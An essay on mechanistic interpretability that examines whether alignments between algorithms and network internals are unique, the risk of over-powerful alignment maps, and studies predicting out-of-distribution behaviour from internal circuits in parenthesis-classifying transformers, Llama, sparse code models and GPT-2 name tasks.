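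Geiger and colleagues place the theorem in an older debate. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 gave triviality arguments, which aim to show that on a naive definition of implementation, almost any physical system performs almost any computation. Many philosophers thought requiring the system's causal structure to match the computation as well would solve the problem. The theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough without some limit on how an analyst may describe the system.

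### Alignments with networks that haven't learned anything

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps by gradient descent. They repeated distributed alignment search with three types of map: one that used individual neurons, one that was linear, like the rotations in the original method, and a non-linear one made from a reversible neural network. A reversible network is suitable because its input can be recovered from its output.

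In a small network trained to compare pairs, non-linear maps found the variables for matching pairs with close to perfect IIA in every layer. Linear maps were much less successful in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so an analyst who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network works out early on whether the pairs match and later discards that information. The most complex map also reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

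The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tried to align it with Pythia language models of up to 410 million weights. Only the larger models learn the task in training, but the non-linear map achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of every size.

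The theorem doesn't explain this result, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task and so violates the fifth assumption. A more likely explanation is that the map learned to do the task. Each intervention passes the model's activations through the map and back, so a powerful map can compute the right answer and put it where the model will output it. If so, a perfect IIA is mostly evidence about the map rather than the model.

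Non-linear maps didn't always succeed. One algorithm for comparing pairs copied the first object and did everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three types of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. With 1,280,000 examples, it never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples. The map could apparently memorise a small set of answers but not a large one.

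### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious restriction is to go back to linear maps, which rules out the construction in the proof. Linear maps also fit the mechanism better, because a neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of activations. It can respond directly to a linearly encoded variable but may be unable to use one that only a complicated function can extract. A rotation also can't make the second circuit for comparing pairs look like the ordinary one, because it would set *D*₂ to a weighted sum of values from the base and the source, and no cutoff on a weighted sum can determine whether two bits are equal.

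Linear maps also did better at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours the view that models encode information linearly, but say they can't formalise this intuition. Even with a linear map, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task itself.

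Some networks use non-linear encodings. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A linear search would miss these variables. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large language model, so the restriction to linear encodings may be a reasonable working assumption there. But it would be odd if *h* failed to represent red only because the network had used a non-linear encoding.

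The restriction also doesn't make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues aligned algorithms with individual neurons and groups of neurons, without rotation, and still found several perfect alignments. If one feature carries both of the coinciding variables, "red" and "round", they have the same IIA under any map, linear or not.

### Penalising complicated maps

Instead of banning non-linear maps, we could make them pay for their complexity. An alignment might then score

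IIA − λ × (complexity of the map),

where λ is the amount of accuracy we are willing to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues see the same trade-off in an earlier debate about probes. Researchers proposed limiting how much a probe could memorise, reporting accuracy and complexity together, or preferring the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate never reached a solution. For alignment maps, too, there is no agreed value of λ and no agreed measure of complexity.

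A penalty would help in some cases. If *h* follows a separate colour part, the hypothesis "red" fits the mixed states without any special map, while "round" needs a map that sends them somewhere else, so almost any sensible penalty would favour "red". But a penalty can't separate the two hypotheses if they use the same map, as they do when the search aligns a single variable with *h*. It also helps little when the candidates are about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more node, and in their experiments simplicity never singled out one explanation.

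Fixing the map before comparing the hypotheses seems better than arguing over the value of λ. If an analyst has identified the colour and shape parts by working forwards from the pixels, she has a reason for the alignment that doesn't depend on what the "red" or "round" hypothesis predicts about mixed states. Since she can no longer adjust the map to suit each hypothesis, she can again use the mixed states to distinguish them. This works only if the network has such parts and she can trace them from the pixels, which is much harder in a large model.

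### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different quantities but predict the same experimental results. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network's behaviour.

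This attitude is reasonable for the XOR network, where all the explanations predict the same output for every input. They could still make different predictions about what happens if someone damages the network or trains it further, as the two theories of Evans's hundred-sentence language did. A researcher who only wants to predict the outputs can ignore that.

This attitude is much less satisfactory for red and round. Accepting both hypotheses about *h* would mean not predicting how *h* will respond to a red cube, which is what we wanted to know. A pragmatist therefore has as much reason as anyone else to look for evidence that distinguishes the two hypotheses.

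Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating such a situation as unresolved. They distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role, because the same effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of what the part does. For example, if a researcher removes one of a language model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, later parts sometimes partly compensate for the loss, to a degree that varies between inputs. The change in the output therefore reflects the response of the rest of the model as well as the missing head. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, and then derive where and when an intervention should have effects and which quantities it should leave unchanged. The test of *h* with mixed states follows this advice.

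### Requiring alignments to generalise

The map in the proof is essentially a lookup table. It stores answers for a fixed list of inputs, so there is no reason to expect it to work on any others. We could exclude it by requiring that an alignment also work on inputs that weren't used to construct it. Sutter and colleagues tried this with the sentences about Juana and Kristi. When the sentences used to train the map had no names in common with the test sentences, IIA on the test sentences was low. They think generalisation should have a central role in causal abstraction, and Geiger and colleagues also regard it as the mark of an alignment that explains something.

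How much the requirement achieves depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The perfect scores for untrained models also came from sentences the map hadn't seen, but these were of the same kind as its training sentences. The map failed only when the names were new as well. The test therefore has to vary whatever the alignment might have memorised, and holding back some of the data at random isn't enough.

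More pictures of red balls and green cubes can't show whether *h* represents "red" or "round". Joshi and colleagues point out that we can't test whether two properties vary independently unless we observe one changing without the other. Here, that means showing the network a red cube or a green ball.

Such inputs would limit even the unrestricted maps, because the fifth assumption requires the algorithm to agree with the network on every input considered. If the inputs include a red cube and the network outputs 1 for it, no map, however complicated, can align the network perfectly with "round".

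But an analyst who has a picture of a red cube can read off *h* without any alignment. The mechanism account was supposed to give an answer before any input separated the two properties, yet under the strictest version of this requirement, she has to wait for such an input. She would still learn something from the alignment that the activation alone doesn't reveal, such as whether *h* responds through the colour part, but this wouldn't be an advance prediction.

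She can compromise by testing the alignment on inputs that vary in something other than colour and shape. Suppose she finds the colour and shape parts using small objects on plain backgrounds, and the same alignment then works for large objects on patterned backgrounds. The map is then less likely to be a lookup table, and she has more reason to trust it when she creates a mixed state. To predict the response to a real red cube, she also has to assume that the colour part responds to the cube as it does to a red ball.

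This argument is inductive, so it can fail. The map for the sentences about names worked on new sentences but failed on new names, and an alignment that works on new sizes and backgrounds might likewise fail on a red cube. How much she should trust the argument depends on how often alignments that work on familiar inputs also predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones, which she can learn only from experiments.

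## Whether internals measured on training data predict behaviour on new inputs

Researchers have begun to test whether they can predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from what they find inside it on familiar ones. If they can, the internals are evidence about a feature's total extension, *E*, before anyone tries the inputs that separate red from round. That would be very useful, but it wouldn't show that the internals help determine what the feature represents. Carnap's investigator could predict her robot's answers from its blueprint, even though only the answers mattered to meaning on Carnap's definition. A part of a network can even be good evidence of the network's behaviour without helping to produce it.

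### Strings of parentheses that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of parentheses. Two rules gave the right answer for every training string. Under the equal-count rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses not outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

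| String | Equal counts? | Properly nested? | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | yes | yes | yes |
| `()))` | no | no | yes |
| `())(` | yes | no | no |

The fourth combination is impossible because a properly nested string always has equal counts. This leaves only one value missing, so by the earlier formula 2^(3 − 2) = 2 rules fit the training data.

Li and colleagues then gave each network 1,000 new strings with equal counts but improper nesting. A network's *nesting score* is the share of these strings it rejects, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%.

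The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads in each. They also differed in weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, and in the random seeds for their starting weights and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the kind used in training. On the new strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0%, and 61 of those had only one layer. Another 28 scored at least 90%, but only three of those scored 100%. Changing only a seed sometimes moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

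Unlike the networks that learned group operations, these tended to cluster around rules that people can name, but the clusters were not sharply separated. Only 53% of the networks settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% before training ended.

### Attention heads that track depth

An attention head collects information from earlier tokens and gives each of them a weight. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the marker that ends the string, where the network produces its answer. They compared them with the *depth* of each position *j*,

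*d*(*j*) = *o*(*j*) − *c*(*j*),

where *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to that position. In `()))`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and −2. A string that reaches a negative depth can't be properly nested.

A head is *depth-tracking* on a string if some threshold divides its attention exactly by depth. Either every token at a negative depth receives at least the threshold and every other token receives less, or the other way round. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that had both kinds of position. Most hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types:

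- A *negative-depth detector* always favours tokens at negative depths.
- A *sign-matching head* favours tokens at negative depths if the string ends at a negative depth, and the other tokens if it doesn't.

Of the networks with hierarchical heads on training-like strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only negative-depth detectors and 8% had both.

Training strings can show that a head tracks depth because depth varies within a string, even though the two rules give the same answer for each full string. Profession and gender could likewise be distinguished inside the classifier, because the underlying language model already had separate features for them. But the training strings can't show whether the network's answer would follow depth or the total count if the two led to different answers.

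### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head had a nesting score above 50%. But they made up only 68% of all the networks that scored above 50%, so nearly half of the networks without such a head must also have scored above 50%. These figures imply that predicting nesting when a hierarchical head was present, and equal counting otherwise, would have been right about 75% of the time, compared with about 70% for predicting nesting for every network. The presence of a hierarchical head is therefore a strong sign of the nesting rule, but its absence is little help in predicting which rule a network follows.

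Li and colleagues also tested predictions about networks they had set aside. They scored a method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Set-aside networks chosen at random | Set-aside networks with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
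| Five simple statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Training settings predicted behaviour on new inputs better than internals did, as long as other networks with the same settings were available for comparison. For unfamiliar settings, they were almost useless as predictors, while the internals kept some of their predictive value. The five statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, although they don't refer to nesting. So a researcher can predict behaviour from internals without knowing what they represent.

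A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. In training, each model saw sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", in which the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so it could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main auxiliary to the front. In the test sentences, these were different verbs. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", for example, the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main auxiliary is "does".

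In 59 of the 79 models, Li and colleagues found a head that consistently attended to the main auxiliary just before the question began. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule on the test sentences, compared with about two thirds of all 79. The difference is modest, but the case closely matches the red and round example. In the training sentences, the main auxiliary was always the first auxiliary, so the head could equally well have been detecting the first auxiliary. Its presence still helped to predict what the model would do on the test sentences.

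### What the training strings concealed

To test whether the networks relied on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head in a network spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.5% on average (0.6% in a later version of the paper), but the effects on new strings were often large. The correlation between a network's change on training-like strings and its change on new ones was only 0.24.

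An analyst who had only the training strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, and would have been badly wrong about the new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can compensate for the loss of these patterns on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a part may be important even if removing it has no visible effect on inputs like the training data.

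Evening out the attention lowered the nesting score in networks with negative-depth detectors, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply the nesting rule. Surprisingly, it raised the score in networks with sign-matching heads, which means those heads were suppressing nesting even though both types were about equally associated with it. Li and colleagues got the same result when they altered one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

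However, they had sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted by behaviour on training-like strings instead, evening out the attention tended to lower the nesting score for both types of head. An analyst without the new strings therefore couldn't have used the head types to tell which networks contained suppressing heads.

One reason is that the types themselves were unstable. About 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on training-like strings became negative-depth detectors on the new ones. This may look like a change of role, but the definition of a sign-matching head conceals another pair of coinciding variables. A training string that reaches a negative depth isn't properly nested, so its counts are unequal and it never ends at depth 0. Every new string ends at exactly 0. Two rules for the head therefore agree throughout training:

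| Final depth of the string | In training? | Favours other tokens if the final depth is 0 or more | Favours other tokens only if the final depth is above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | yes | negative-depth tokens | negative-depth tokens |
| Above 0 | yes | other tokens | other tokens |
| Exactly 0 | no | other tokens | negative-depth tokens |

A head that followed the rule in the last column would be classified as sign-matching on the training strings and as a negative-depth detector on the new ones, even though it followed the same rule on both. It isn't clear how many of the 25% were like this. But calling a head "sign-matching" already implied a claim about strings that end at depth 0, which no training string could support.

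Li and colleagues trained 30 one-layer networks without weight decay, and 18 of them accepted a new string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. (The first version of the paper reported 12 such networks.) The networks can't have relied on this rule for the training strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that should be rejected.

Li and colleagues hypothesise that the rule comes from a leftover circuit that is useful early in training and that the network later learns to suppress, but only on familiar inputs. In support of this, no one-layer network with weight decay followed the rule, and earlier research suggests that weight decay removes such circuits. Many one-layer networks also seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase during training. However, Li and colleagues haven't identified the circuit.

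If the hypothesis is right, the circuit resembles the silent units that affected *h* only in mixed states. An account of what produced the training answers would omit the circuit, even though it determines the answers on new inputs. The first-symbol rule also shows a limit of the earlier count of two fitting rules, which covered only rules defined by total count and nesting because nobody had thought to include the first symbol.

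### Prediction without the right mechanism

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs, even if the parts it describes don't cause that behaviour. They connect this to a dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that a theory about quarks is about real things, while instrumentalists hold that its purpose is to predict what we observe, which it can do whether or not quarks exist. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist position about hierarchical structure in their networks. They claim only to have found traces from which they can infer the rule, not a true hierarchical mechanism.

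The researchers compare their method with genetics studies that link inherited traits, such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes, so it may not be a better test than a correlation. Evening out a head's attention might likewise disrupt more than the researchers intended.

This position is reasonable if the aim is prediction, because a reliable sign would be enough to predict how *h* will respond to a red cube. But Li and colleagues began with an intuition that hierarchical attention would accompany a hierarchical rule, and they could confirm that this sign was reliable only by testing many other networks on strings that separate the two rules. An analyst with one network and no separating inputs has no such evidence, so she has to work out the prediction from that network's own connections.

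The correlation also gives no reason to assign the head a content that matches the rule. A person's red hair may be evidence of how they will respond to a painkiller, but it doesn't represent that response. An instrumentalist could reply that "*h* represents red" means only that this description predicts *h* well. That is the extensionalist's position again, and it implies that *h* can't be mistaken.

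Li and colleagues describe the conflict between correlation and causation in the parenthesis networks as "a proof of existence", and they don't claim that predictive parts usually work against the behaviour they predict. In the models that formed questions, removing the heads' attention patterns changed the average score on the test sentences by less than one percentage point.

### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

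Causal role mattered much more in experiments by Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025). In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct after a distribution shift. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer but made the model less accurate.

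| Task | Accuracy on familiar prompts | More damaging change | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a price is between two limits | 96% | Typing errors | 80% |
| Choose which of two names completes a sentence | 98% | Rephrased sentences | 71% |
| Recall facts | 90% | Different examples in the prompt | 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | Distracting text | 55% |
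| Follow an instruction | 97% | Rephrased prompt | 92% |

Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, is based on interchange interventions.

1. The researchers start with a high-level model of how the language model solves the task. They use distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry its key variable on familiar prompts.
2. They run the language model on a new prompt and record the value of that variable.
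3. They insert this value into runs on several familiar prompts that the language model answers correctly.
4. They check how consistently the outputs match what the high-level model predicts for that value. If they match well, the researchers predict that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

In the price task, for example, the variable might have the value "within the limits" on a new prompt. If the language model computed this value in its usual way, inserting it into other runs should reliably produce the corresponding answer.

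Another method, *value probing*, takes less compute. It trains a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value. On a new prompt, the classifier's confidence in the most likely value is used to predict whether the language model's answer is correct. A value close to the boundary between "within the limits" and "outside the limits" suggests that the answer is wrong.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. On the altered prompts, counterfactual simulation raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods and did best in 8 of 10 tests. When the names in the name task came from another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, while the best method based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.767. A classifier that used activations from the last token of the prompt scored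 0.822 on familiar prompts but only 0.444 on rephrased ones, worse than guessing. Value probing was less consistent and usually did worse than counterfactual simulation.

These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, who compared different networks and asked which rule each had learned. A side effect of learning a rule can be a good sign that a network has learned it. Huang and colleagues compared different answers from the same language model. Checking whether the model has computed the variable its answer depends on helps to tell which answers are wrong.

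The success with foreign names is encouraging because the researchers searched only for linear directions, whereas the unrestricted alignment maps failed on unseen names. But a high IIA did not guarantee good predictions. Scores for predicting correctness generally rose with IIA, but not once IIA was close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the language model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

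Counterfactual simulation also can't determine whether *h* represents red or round. It requires running the network on the new input, so an analyst would already need a picture of a red cube. Even then, the search would find the same directions whether she called the feature "red" or "round". If the method gave the red cube a high score, she would learn that *h* had one of its usual values there and that later parts of the network responded normally. Whether the output was correct would depend on whether someone wanted a red detector or a roundness detector.

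### Circuits that foretold a failure

Li and colleagues needed many networks to connect internals with behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI derived predictions from the connections within a single model, which had learned to write Python code and whose weights were mostly zero. They studied how the model computes whether to end a list with one closing square bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another.

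The circuit first activates an internal channel at each opening bracket. An attention head then averages this activity over all the tokens so far, and the model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. If the average is above a threshold, a second head makes the model more likely to output two closing brackets.

The model therefore uses something like the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15.

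| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket | one bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets | two brackets |
| Flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets | one bracket |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket | two brackets |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of failure, then confirmed them. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list made it close the list only once. The second failure occurred in the complete model as well as in the isolated circuit, and it closely tracked the decline in the averaged signal.

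Of these experiments, this one comes closest to predicting how *h* will respond to a red cube. On short lists without stray brackets, nesting depth and the density of opening brackets are correlated. The wiring indicated that the model was using density, and its behaviour on inputs where the two differed confirmed this.

The successful prediction doesn't settle what the averaged signal represents, because two accounts fit the same wiring and the same failures. On the upstream account, the signal represents the density of opening brackets and is accurate even on long lists. On a downstream account based on what made the signal useful in training, it could represent the depth of nesting, in which case it is wrong about long lists.

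It is also unclear how far the method extends. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Models with so few non-zero weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that the weakness isn't limited to sparse models. But different mechanisms could produce the same failure, so this doesn't prove that the ordinary models contain the same circuit.

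Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) made a similar prediction about a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they studied how it places line breaks in fixed-width text. They found attention heads that compare the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines, and that attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team used the attention patterns to propose a specific way the mechanism could fail, and tested it with a textual equivalent of a visual illusion.

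Such a prediction is more impressive if nobody would have thought of the failure without the circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. When a sentence mentions John and Mary and then has John give something to someone, the circuit suppresses the repeated name, John, and so favours Mary. They used this to design misleading prompts that also repeat the other name. But they acknowledged that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort.

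*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the same circuit misrepresents the model on prompts where both names occur twice. The isolated circuit chooses the right name more often than the complete model does. In the complete model, one of the heads that suppress names divides its attention between the second occurrences of both names. The isolated circuit lacks the connections that carry one of these names to the head, so the head concentrates on the other, which happens to be wrong, and suppresses it. The missing connections made no such difference on the original prompts, which repeated only one name.

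Researchers had left out the connections that explained the model's errors on the new prompts, because the circuit worked without them on familiar prompts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability.

High agreement on familiar prompts can hide such omissions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain a model's errors as well as its successes. The model chose the wrong name on 640 of 60,000 prompts for the name task. A proposed circuit that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model on 98.9% of the prompts but predict none of its errors.
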